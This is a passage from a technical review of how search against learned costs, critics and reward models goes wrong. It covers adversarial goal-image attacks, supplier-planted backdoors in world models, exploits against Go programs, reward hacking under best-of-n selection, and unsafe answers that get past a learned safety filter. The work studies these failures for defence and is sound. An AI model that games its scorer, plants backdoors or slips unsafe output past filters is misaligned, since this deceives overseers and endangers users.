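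Both studies provide little evidence about the catastrophes that worry Turner and Byrnes. The failed plans left a dot on the wrong side of a wall or a cube in the wrong place. The objectives included no guardrail costs, so the experiments could not test whether a search would find plans that wrongly appear to respect guardrails. All the tests that executed plans ran in simulators. Agrawal and colleagues also tried their method on recordings of human body movement, but could only compare planned poses with recorded ones.

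### When the prediction is right and the plan still fails

Comparing predicted with real cost reveals errors in the predicted states but not in the cost function, because the same function computes both costs. If the latent distance is a poor measure of task success, a plan's predicted and real costs can match exactly and the plan can still fail.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, separated these errors by executing every candidate in a fixed set. For each of 64 starting states per task, they took 300 action sequences from the last round of a CEM search with LeWM and ranked them by predicted cost and, separately, by the cost computed from the real outcome. The top 30 sequences in the two rankings had between 2.6 and 4.1 in common on average, depending on the task, while two random lists of 30 would share 3 on average.

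By the last round, the model's ranking of the remaining candidates was almost useless for finding the top 30. This may do little harm if the candidates are all good and nearly equivalent. On PushT, one of these tasks, CEM with LeWM lost only 8% of its solved problems in the test by Tian and colleagues.

The real outcomes also help show whether ranking errors came from the predictions or the cost. On PushT, the correlation between a candidate's rank by cost and its rank by physical error was 0.19 with predicted outcomes and 0.63 with real ones. On Reacher, it rose from 0.46 to 0.98. The cost was useful on both tasks, but prediction errors made its rankings less accurate. On Cube, both correlations were near zero, so a perfect predictor would not have helped the planner choose among these candidates.

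Min and colleagues also explain why a low average error can mislead a developer. Suppose that a planner compares $K$ candidates from one starting state. Let $e_j$ be the error for candidate $j$, meaning its predicted final latent state minus the real one, and let $\bar e$ be the average of these errors over the candidates. The average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|e_j\|^2 = \|\bar e\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|e_j - \bar e\|^2.$$

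The first term on the right is an error that all the candidates share. The second is error in the differences between candidates, and a planner needs those differences to choose a plan. The shared error was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the choice of plans more than correcting only the shared error did, even though it left more total error.

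The shared error can still harm planning, since shifting all the predictions can change their distances from the goal by different amounts. In a separate experiment with LeWM on PushT and Reacher, correcting the shared error worked better. Ordinary training reduces the total error without specifically reducing the part that matters for a given planner. In an extreme case, the researchers removed the term that keeps LeWM's latent states from collapsing together. The prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, because nearly identical states are easy to predict, but planning success fell on every task.

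*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) attributes failures on longer journeys in TwoRoom to the cost function. In Singh's reproduction of LeWM, the predictor stayed fairly accurate 75 steps ahead, three times as far as the planner looked. But the cost, squared latent distance, had a correlation of only 0.43 with true distance. It stopped rising at about 80 units from the goal and fell beyond about 120, so a distant agent could lower its cost by moving farther away, even if the model predicted the dynamics perfectly.

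Planning sometimes fails because the search is too weak. *IMWM* (2026) replaced the learned predictor with the environment's true dynamics and kept the same encoder, cost function and CEM budget. Planning barely improved, and on one task it got worse. *IMWM* attributes the remaining failures to the search running out of budget before it found a good plan. More search would be the natural remedy there, but it cut DINO-WM's success rate on Wall from 39% to 28%.

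## Experiments on learned energies and critics

Learned scores are easiest to test in systems without a world model. These systems search directly over answers and use a network to score each one, so any harm from further search must come from the score.

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, set out the theory behind such systems. An energy function $E$ defines a probability distribution,

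$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Low-energy answers are therefore the likely ones, and with a correct energy, a lower value always means a more probable answer. Dai and Du treat refining one answer step by step and picking the best of many answers as two ways of minimizing the same energy. They warn that success depends on how accurate the energy is and how well the search can minimize it.

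### Energy-Based Transformers

A standard language model computes the probabilities of the next token in one pass. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that searches for them instead. Its energy $E_\theta(x, \hat y)$ measures how badly a guess $\hat y$ at the probabilities fits the preceding text $x$. The model starts from a random guess $\hat y_0$ and repeatedly moves it a little in the direction that lowers the energy, as a gradient planner does with its actions.

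Training includes this search. For each piece of text, the system takes $N$ steps, compares the final guess $\hat y_N$ with the actual next token, and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the difference. This requires differentiating through all $N$ steps, which means computing gradients of gradients. The training loss depends only on the final guess, so no example gives a correct value for the energy itself.

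The researchers also varied the search during training so that the energy would stay reliable under other kinds of search. They added random noise to the steps, randomized the step size and number of steps, and saved earlier guesses in a buffer so that later descents could continue from them.

Extra computation at run time, used to take more steps per token and to generate several candidate guesses and keep the one with the lowest energy, improved perplexity by up to 29%. Perplexity is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual text. An ordinary transformer gained nothing because it cannot make extra passes on a single token. Gains were largest on the datasets least like the training text, where one might have expected the search to do the most harm by exploiting errors in the energy.

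An experiment on a bracket-matching task tested which parts of the training mattered. The table gives the improvement in perplexity from extra computation.

| Training | More steps | More steps and several candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.2% | 18.7% |
| Without noise | 17.2% | 17.0% |
| Without the buffer | 14.8% | 17.8% |
| Without a random number of steps | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Without a random step size | −1.5% | 0.2% |

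With a fixed step size in training, taking more minimization steps made the predictions slightly worse, even though the researchers had trained the energy through its own minimization. The benefit of more steps therefore depended heavily on training with varied searches. The models were also small, trained from scratch, and too weak to score well on many standard tests, so Gladstone and colleagues mostly report perplexity. Their results don't show whether longer minimization would produce more correct answers in a strong model.

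### A robot controller whose energy settles

In *EqC*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a robot controller that searches over actions in a similar way. In the version they used to study convergence, the controller starts with a random sequence of 16 actions, improves it by following the gradient of a learned energy, carries out the first eight actions and searches again. The controller maximizes energy rather than minimizing it because high energy is good in their convention, but this makes no practical difference.

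On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the energy had made 99% of its total change by step 7 and more than 99.9% by step 9. The average size of the gradient fell from 49.3 at the start to about 1 by step 14. Shrinking steps alone would not explain this fall, because the gradient measures the slope of the energy, not the distance moved. The later steps had little effect on success. The controller succeeded in 94.0% of attempts with all 32 steps, and in 94.2% when the researchers stopped each search once the gradient was small, which took 11.1 steps on average.

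EqC gets this stability without training through the minimization. It trains the energy's gradient at points along a straight line from random noise to an action sequence that a human expert demonstrated. The gradient is trained to point toward the demonstration, with a strength that falls to zero at the end of the line, so a search that reaches an action like the expert's tends to stay there. This energy measures how closely an action resembles what an expert would do in the same situation. LeCun's planner instead scores predicted outcomes and is supposed to handle goals for which nobody has demonstrated a solution, so its cost has no such stable points built in.

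The energy can also settle when the action is bad, and about 6% of the LIBERO attempts failed. Zhang and colleagues found a better warning sign in the path of the search. Their alarm compares the energy gained at each stage with the gain that the training rule implies, and goes off after several large mismatches in a row. In simulation, it caught 77.9% of failures and raised false alarms in 8.5% of successful attempts. An earlier detector, running on a standard controller, caught 61.3% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 10.2%.

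They also used the alarm, which is based on how the search reached its answer, to decide when a human should take over and demonstrate a recovery. On a real robot folding garments, two rounds of training on these recoveries raised success from 30% to 98.3%. The same number of recoveries raised it only to 61.7% when the trigger was instead the size of the gradient at the final action, which measures whether the search had settled.

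### Lower energy and worse answers in BayesPO

Zhou and Ou (2026), in *BayesPO*, minimized an energy over the wording of instructions to a language model. Each task came with six examples, such as a word and its second letter. For an instruction $\rho$, the energy was

$$U(\rho) = -\log P(\rho) - \sum_{i=1}^{6} \log P(y_i \mid \rho, x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is an example's input and $y_i$ its correct output. The first term is low for instructions that read like natural text. The second is low when the instruction makes the model likely to give the right outputs. The search changed one token at a time, guided by gradients, and ran eight copies at different levels of randomness so that it could escape poor solutions.

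Stronger search helped in a small test with a known answer, restoring a missing line of a Chinese poem. A single search stayed stuck on the wrong line, while a search with nine copies found the right one, which also had lower energy. Results were mixed on a benchmark of 24 tasks, where Zhou and Ou started from instructions written by another method and ran 1,000 rounds of search per task. Average accuracy on new inputs rose from 60.0% to 63.2%, with gains on 13 tasks, losses on nine and no change on two. One task, naming the second letter of a word, accounts for more than two thirds of the net gain.

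Zhou and Ou list the energy before and after the search for six of the tasks.

| Task | Energy before | Energy after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second letter of a word | 178 | 91 | 10% | 63% |
| Word meaning in context | 236 | 129 | 8% | 34% |
| Picking out members of a category | 324 | 147 | 81% | 49% |
| Words starting with a given letter | 191 | 141 | 33% | 14% |
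| Difference of two numbers | 86 | 72 | 100% | 100% |
| Active to passive voice | 110 | 66 | 100% | 100% |

The energy fell on all six tasks, and it fell most on the task that lost the most accuracy. On that task, the search had added an overly specific length requirement, which probably suited the six examples but not the test questions. On the starting-letter task, the search had changed a general reference to an input sentence into a reference to a "selected SMS."

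The energy was correct about the six examples, but it was a poor proxy because six examples are too few to represent a whole task, and because it could also fall when an instruction merely became more fluent. Even a successful instruction could be odd. For choosing the larger of two animals, the search produced an instruction to take two numbers and find the more significant one, and accuracy rose from 51% to 66%. A person reading that instruction would not have guessed that it worked, and may be no better at spotting the ones that fail by reading alone.

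### What training through the search protects

An ordinary scorer learns from examples collected beforehand, and the search then takes it to answers unlike those examples. Training through the minimization reduces this mismatch. If a false low point diverts the search, the final guess is wrong, the training loss rises, and the next update changes the energy in that region. Gladstone and colleagues compare their model to a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fakes and another learns to detect them. Their model uses a single network for both tasks, since its gradient produces the answer and its energy scores it. They argue that this avoids the problem of a separate generator searching for the weaknesses of a fixed scorer.

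Agrawal and colleagues tried a similar idea, online world modeling, on DINO-WM, but they collected the planner's mistakes only once. An Energy-Based Transformer repeats the correction at every training step, which may be why it works better. The comparison is loose, though, because online world modeling corrects predictions of the physical world, while an Energy-Based Transformer corrects a score.

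Training through the search gives this protection only if every training case has a correct answer. For text, that answer is the next token. A planner with a new goal has no correct plan to train against. For a guardrail against hurting people, somebody would have to label the outcomes of the plans that the search finds. If the labels are wrong or too few, the training will make the search reliably find wrong plans. Such training could not have fixed BayesPO's instructions without more examples.

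Adding learned energies together creates another problem. In theory, if each energy is 0 when a requirement holds and 10 when it fails, the sum is 0 only when all the requirements hold. With learned energies, an error in one term can offset a penalty in another. Suppose the best acceptable plan has a task energy of 2 and a guardrail energy of 0. A second plan breaks the guardrail, and the guardrail term correctly gives it 10. If the task network wrongly gives this plan −9, its total is 1, and the planner chooses it over the acceptable plan.

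Oarga and Du (2025) studied sums of this kind on puzzles in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*. They trained an energy for single rows of a chessboard, then applied it to every row, column and diagonal at once to place eight queens so that none attacks another. Their search evolved 1,024 candidate boards in parallel and repeatedly copied those with low energy. Of 100 results, 97 were valid, compared with 41 for the best competing method. Using more candidates improved the results, so a stronger search of the summed energy helped in this case.

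Oarga and Du report that inaccuracies can build up as more energies are summed, and that the total may then be lowest for invalid solutions. They correct this by training the sum again on correct solutions to the full problem. That is easy for puzzles, where a short program can check any answer. In LeCun's architecture, the total cost is also a sum, but the configurator changes the weights from task to task. Developers would therefore have to correct a different sum for each set of weights, including many they had never seen in use.

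### Overestimated values in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2, a widely used system for controlling simulated robots, has a world model, a critic and a policy. It uses a version of MPPI to search over short plans, typically three steps long, and scores a plan by

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h r(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H \hat V(z_H),$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward, $\gamma$ a discount slightly below one, and $\hat V$ the critic's estimate for the last predicted state. Higher is better here, so an overestimated value corresponds to an underestimated cost.

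*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic's estimates for starting states with the average discounted reward over 100 episodes in which the policy acted without the planner. The planner was left out because the critic learns to estimate the policy's results, not the planner's. The error was 15% for a one-legged hopper with four action dimensions and 231% for a trotting dog with 36. For humanoid robots with 61 action dimensions, it was 746% on a sliding task and 2,159% on a running task. On the running task, the critic's estimate was more than 22 times the true value, and the error did not tend to shrink during training.

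Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the planner and the policy, both of which choose actions. The planner acts in the simulator, so the stored experience consists of its actions. But the critic's training target uses the value of the action that the policy would take next, which the planner may never have taken. The critic must then estimate that value from dissimilar cases, and the estimate becomes part of the target for other states. If the policy acted in the simulator, it would try the overrated action, and the lower-than-predicted reward would correct the estimate. The planner chooses a better action instead, so the error remains.

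They illustrate this with a small map of six states, two of which are endings. An agent that starts on the left and looks one step ahead always reaches the ending worth 10, so it never learns that it overrates the other ending. If it later starts on the right, the uncorrected estimate leads it to the worse ending.

This finding complicates Byrnes's point that experience can correct a critic but not the frozen part of the cost, because experience corrects a critic only in situations the agent reaches. LeCun's simplest critic avoids the problem in TD-MPC2 because it learns from costs the agent has recorded, not from guesses about actions the agent never took. It would still lack data on situations the planner had so far avoided.

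Looking several steps ahead reduces a planner's dependence on the critic. Lin and colleagues prove that planning $H$ steps ahead reduces this dependence to at most $\gamma^{H-1}$ times that of a policy that relies on the critic alone. The guarantee is weak for short plans. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and three steps, the factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only 2%.

Their fix leaves the planner alone and changes the policy. To the usual training objective, they add a term that rewards the policy for choosing actions that the planner was likely to choose:

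$$\mathcal L_\pi = -\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\left[\,Q(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \beta \log \mu(a \mid s)\,\right].$$

Here $Q$ is the critic's value for an action, the $\alpha$ term keeps the policy varied, and $\mu$ is the distribution of the planner's past actions. The critic's targets then mostly involve actions that have data. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It brought the estimates much closer to the true values on all four tasks and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on the humanoid tasks. On seven tasks with simulated dogs and simpler humanoids, it improved the average score only slightly.

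In a test on two tasks, a policy that imitated the planner and ignored the critic did nearly as well as the full method. Keeping the policy close to familiar actions therefore seems to matter more than the exact form of the penalty. But the higher scores can't all be credited to a more accurate critic, because TD-MPC2's policy also proposes some of the plans the planner considers.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tests a gradient-based planner with the networks of TD-MPC2 and with those of BMPC, a successor whose policy learns by imitating the planner. On one group of tasks, TD-MPC2 averaged 657 points with its own planner, MPPI, and 367 when its policy acted alone. The gradient-based planner raised the policy's score to only 433. With BMPC's networks, it beat BMPC's own MPPI planner by 20.5% on average across 24 tasks.

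Spieler and Behnke attribute the difference to BMPC's better policy, which leads to more accurate value estimates. They note that gradient-based planning depends heavily on the accuracy of these estimates. MPPI also starts from a wider variety of plans, so it is less easily trapped. Even with BMPC, more optimization steps or a longer horizon reduced performance on some tasks, and they suggest that errors in the world model may be the cause.

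These experiments show that a critic inside a planner can be wrong by a factor of 20 and that ordinary training may not correct it. None of them measured how much the critic overrated the plans that the planner selected, so they don't show how much of the lost performance came from the search selecting the plans that the critic misjudged most.

### Attacks on the goal image

An outside attacker wants the system to fail and can change individual pixels in an image, whereas a planner controls only its own actions. A successful attack shows that a learned function has large errors close to ordinary inputs, but not how often a planner's search would run into them without an attacker, as CEM did when it found adversarial plans on Wall.

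Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, attacked LeWorldModel by altering the goal image on PushT. They changed each pixel by at most 4 of the 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. The changes made the encoder represent the block in a different place. Success, measured over 300 episodes, fell from 87% to 32%, while random noise of twice the size had no effect.

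The planner still worked properly, but it planned toward a false goal. When the researchers gave it an ordinary image of that false goal, success at the real task was 18%, so the disguised change caused most of the drop in success that replacing the goal image entirely would have caused. With changes of up to 8 levels, the block ended closer to the false position than to the true one in 65% of episodes.

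The attack also worked on LeWorldModel's other three test environments. At 8 levels, success fell from 86% to 30% in TwoRoom, from 61% to 26% on Reacher and from 70% to 53% on Cube. The drop on Cube was smaller mostly because the cube was already close enough to the goal at the start of 73% of episodes, so a false goal did less harm.

LeWorldModel has a built-in check called surprise, which compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next camera image. The check can't detect a false goal, because the world model never predicts the goal image. When the researchers altered the camera images consistently instead of the goal image, the check caught only about half of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. LeWorldModel is also trained with a regularizer, the type of method LeCun prefers for shaping an energy. The regularizer controls how latent states spread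 out over a batch of images, but it doesn't limit how much a small change to one image can move that image's latent state.

While preparing the attack, Bhosikar and colleagues measured the latent distance that the planner minimizes. Moving the block 16 pixels produced 59% of the typical latent distance between two unrelated scenes, and moving it 32 pixels produced 88%. The distance therefore indicates how close a scene is to the goal fairly well when the two are nearly alike, but poorly otherwise. Its rank correlation with the real difference between scenes was 0.41 among the closest 5% of pairs and 0.11 among the rest. Singh found a similar flattening in TwoRoom. Even without an attacker, a planner that starts far from its goal has to choose between plans using cost differences that carry little information.

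The attack required full access to the encoder's weights, which are public, and to the digital image. The researchers did not try it with printed pictures or real cameras.

### Backdoors in shared world models

World models are expensive to train, so many developers will probably download one. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) examines what a dishonest supplier could do. In the experiments, the supplier controls the model's weights before release but not the user's planner, data or goals. The supplier trains the model so that a chosen mark in the camera image changes the model's predictions and makes one specific action look best.

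The user's own optimization picks the action because its predicted cost is lowest; the poisoned model contains no rule that links the mark to the action. In the strongest cases, the mark redirected the robot at every step while it was visible, and the behavior stopped when the mark disappeared. On normal images, the models kept at least about 75% of their usual success and passed the checks a user would likely run. Moderate retraining on clean data could leave the backdoor in place, and retraining heavy enough to remove it badly damaged normal control.

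Riaño and colleagues also succeeded against systems that use the world model to train a policy, which then acts without any search. False predictions are therefore a danger for these systems as well as for run-time planners, because both produce behavior by optimizing against the predictions.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go programs allow a cleaner test of a learned score because they search with the exact rules of the game, so when one misjudges a position, the fault cannot lie in predicted dynamics. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the opponent. The attack exploits positions in which KataGo's stones form a large ring, which KataGo rates as safe until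 it is too late to save.

Extra search gave KataGo limited protection. When it used 10 million search steps per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, the attacker still won 72% of games. A search with exact rules can in principle correct a wrong estimate by reaching the real consequences, but here these lay too many moves ahead. A robot's planner has less to gain from looking further ahead, because it relies on a learned model whose longer predictions are less reliable.

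In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against this weakness: a version of KataGo trained on hand-made examples of it, a version put through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a program with a different network architecture. Some of these defenses stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same ring. Byrnes had predicted a similar result for attempts to patch his robot's weakness for the video clip. However, the Go attackers trained over a very large number of games against one fixed opponent, while a robot's planner searches for a few seconds and has no opponent steering it toward the weak spots.

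## Experiments that pick the best of many language-model answers

Best-of-n selection is the closest language models come to run-time planning. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a learned scorer rates them, and the system returns the one with the highest rating. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as using the scorer to rerank answers rather than to train the model. The weights of both networks stay fixed, and all the optimization happens after the prompt arrives, as it does when a planner draws a batch of action sequences and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost. A larger n makes the search stronger, and because answers are easier to produce and check than robot plans, researchers have raised n into the tens of thousands and measured the quality of the selected answers.

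### A verifier for word problems

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found early on that a larger n can make results worse. They collected 8,500 grade-school math problems, the GSM8K dataset, and fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve them. For each training problem, a model generated 100 solutions, and the researchers labeled each one by whether it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second network, the verifier, to predict that label. On new problems, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

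With networks of 6 billion parameters, the share of problems solved rose as the system chose among more solutions, up to 400, and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that beyond this point the search finds too many "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier." A large solver with a small verifier also did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. They took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

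### The gold-and-proxy experiment

Measuring this effect with human judges is expensive because every point on the curve needs many ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers, and for each pair the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used a small model as the proxy to pick the best of n answers, and treated the gold model's score for that answer as the true objective.

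The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, the average gain in gold score closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of $d$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rate falls as $d$ increases. The gain peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$.

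Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The gold score then peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to 4 nats, or about 150 answers. It returns to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. A developer who used 1,500 answers instead of 150 would lose only about 7% of the peak gain, because $d$ grows very slowly with n.

The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats. They then ran the selection with up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, though it covers only one kind of task and one family of models.

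Larger proxies withstood more optimization. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and $\beta$ fell as the proxy grew. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Training once on four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

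Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different variants of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, selection favors answers whose proxy scores are too high by chance. This makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but can't make it fall. They therefore attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. The experiment doesn't measure how the gold model's scores differ from what people want, including any errors the gold model shares with the proxy, so a system that serves real users may tolerate less optimization before quality falls than these curves suggest.

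### How far selection moves from the model

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula because selection depends only on rank. Let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For a random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, its probability density is $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The divergence is therefore

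$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(n u^{n-1}\right)\right] = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This derivation assumes that no answer is likely to come up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. For long answers, $\delta$ is usually tiny. With $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and n = 1,000, the error is at most 0.002 nats, so the correction hardly affects experiments on long answers like those of Gao and colleagues. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment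 In Large Language Models* (2024) gives matching bounds for other measures of divergence.

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single draw, because the system can return only an answer that appears among the n draws. This limit is stricter than the one on KL divergence, and it doesn't apply to the construction by Kwa and colleagues. In the earlier example with $t = 1{,}000$, their construction makes some rare answers ten million times as likely, which would take best-of-n at least ten million draws.

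### What later work confirmed and revised

Later experiments have found the same rise and fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows it for standard best-of-n on Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K dataset. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate scorer. The survey also cites an analysis that found the pattern inevitable for a broad class of run-time selection methods.

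But accuracy doesn't have to fall. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when it does for questions with a right answer. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. With few answers, the group with the higher mean tends to win. With very many, the group with the larger spread wins, because its extreme scores lie further out. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy rises and then falls, with the turning point at roughly

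$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the scores of right answers have both a higher mean and a larger spread than those of wrong answers, accuracy keeps rising toward 100% as n grows. It rises more slowly than with a perfect checker, which succeeds whenever at least one of the n answers is right.

Because the formula contains an exponential, the turning point varies widely. Using the averages Yano and colleagues report for one scorer on GSM8K, the formula puts it at about 20 answers. For another scorer on harder problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, the result is about 25,000.

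The researchers tested six recent reward models on 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 stored answers for each combination. In 71% of cases, right answers had a higher average score, but wrong answers' scores were more spread out. Under this theory, accuracy in those cases must eventually fall as the number of answers grows. But average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 answers for the four reward models in the table. The table's last two columns cover only the cases where the researchers found reward hacking.

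| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama RM-RB2, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

The hacking cases include only problems where selection went wrong, so they show how badly it can go wrong but not how often. Each case also had only 10,000 stored answers, so the result for the best of 8,192 depends heavily on whether the single top-scoring answer was right. The rising averages are still a useful correction to the older curves, because with these scorers the overall benefit continues well beyond the 400-solution limit seen in 2021, even though accuracy on some problems collapses. Tian and colleagues saw a similar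 mixture in CEM, which began to fail on some problems it had already solved while still solving others.

The larger spread among wrong answers is an example of errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues suspected that such errors caused the decline in gold scores. Yano and colleagues measure the spread but don't explain it. One plausible reason is that there are many more ways to be wrong than right, so wrong answers vary more and some happen to get high scores.

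Theorists disagree about how good best-of-n is with the best choice of n, partly because they measure success differently. Audrey Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that it falls short of the best possible method when the goal is a high average true reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure how often the chosen answer beats an ordinary one, which is closer to how people judge chatbots. They prove that best-of-n is optimal by that measure with the right n. Both analyses find that too large an n leads to reward hacking. The right n depends on the scorer's errors, which a developer doesn't know, although the bound by Aouad and colleagues gives a rough limit on n based on the amount of training data.

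A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how much optimization it can withstand. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a larger reference judge on fixed examples. But when the judges were used to train creative-writing models, the verdict-only judges produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, and a smaller check with another reference judge was inconclusive. Similarly, a low validation loss in world models did not keep CEM from finding adversarial plans.

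### Selection behind a learned safety filter

Many systems use two learned networks to choose an answer. A safety filter rejects the answers it classifies as dangerous, and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one from the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when the filter lets some unsafe answers through. They use the term "safety hacking" for returning an unsafe answer that passed the filter.

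The filter's mistakes put unsafe answers into the permitted set, and the reward model then searches that set for its favorite. Let $\psi$ be the probability that a random answer is unsafe, passes the filter and outscores every safe answer that could pass. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at least

$$1 - (1 - \psi)^n.$$

With $\psi = 0.01$, this is 63% for n = 100 and 99% for n = 500. The search can return an unsafe answer even when both networks are accurate on average. Wachi and colleagues construct a case in which the probability of a wrongly accepted answer, $\epsilon$, can be made arbitrarily small, and the average errors of both networks shrink with it. A search over a few times $1/\epsilon$ answers still returns an unsafe one almost every time.

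In one simulation, 39% of answers were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and wrongly accepted, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe accepted answers as for the safe ones. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws. When the system picked at random from the accepted answers, this share stayed near its starting level, so selecting by score caused the increase.

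The effect was much smaller with real networks. The researchers took 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, had a Qwen model write 256 answers to each, filtered them with Llama Guard and ranked them with the Beaver reward model. They used a separate classifier to judge which answers were actually unsafe. As n rose from 1 to 256, the unsafe share of the returned answers rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. In most of the failures at n = 256, a safe answer was available, but the reward model scored an unsafe one higher.

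The researchers then replaced Beaver with a newer reward model from the Skywork series and kept the answers, the filter and the safety labels the same. This time the unsafe share fell to 6.8% at n = 256. More search can therefore make a filtered system safer or less safe, depending on how the reward model ranks the unsafe answers that the filter missed.

A planner with guardrails as hard constraints has the same structure. The guardrail costs determine which plans are permitted, and the planner uses the task cost to choose among them. The theorem about $\psi$ requires only that wrongly permitted options score higher than safe ones, and those scores can be accurate. Even a perfectly accurate task cost can therefore lead the planner to a dangerous plan that the guardrail wrongly permits.

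This is likely when the dangerous plan is also the most efficient one. Suppose the most direct route to the block passes through someone's hand, 20% of candidate plans take this route, and the guardrail network catches 99% of them. One candidate in 500 is then dangerous but permitted. If such plans always have the lowest task cost, the planner will choose one 45% of the time when it draws 300 candidates, and 99.8% of the time when it draws 3,000. Skywork may have helped because reward models learn from human preferences and can themselves give harmful answers low scores. A task cost that measures only the distance between the block and its target would not penalize a dangerous plan that the guardrail missed.

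The study doesn't cover guardrails that are added to the total cost as penalties. Its theorems also assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. That assumption fits a planner that samples one batch of plans, but not CEM, where each round of samples depends on the scores from the last. Wachi and colleagues expect that adaptive search may amplify a filter's errors more, but they haven't measured this.

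### How planners differ from best-of-n

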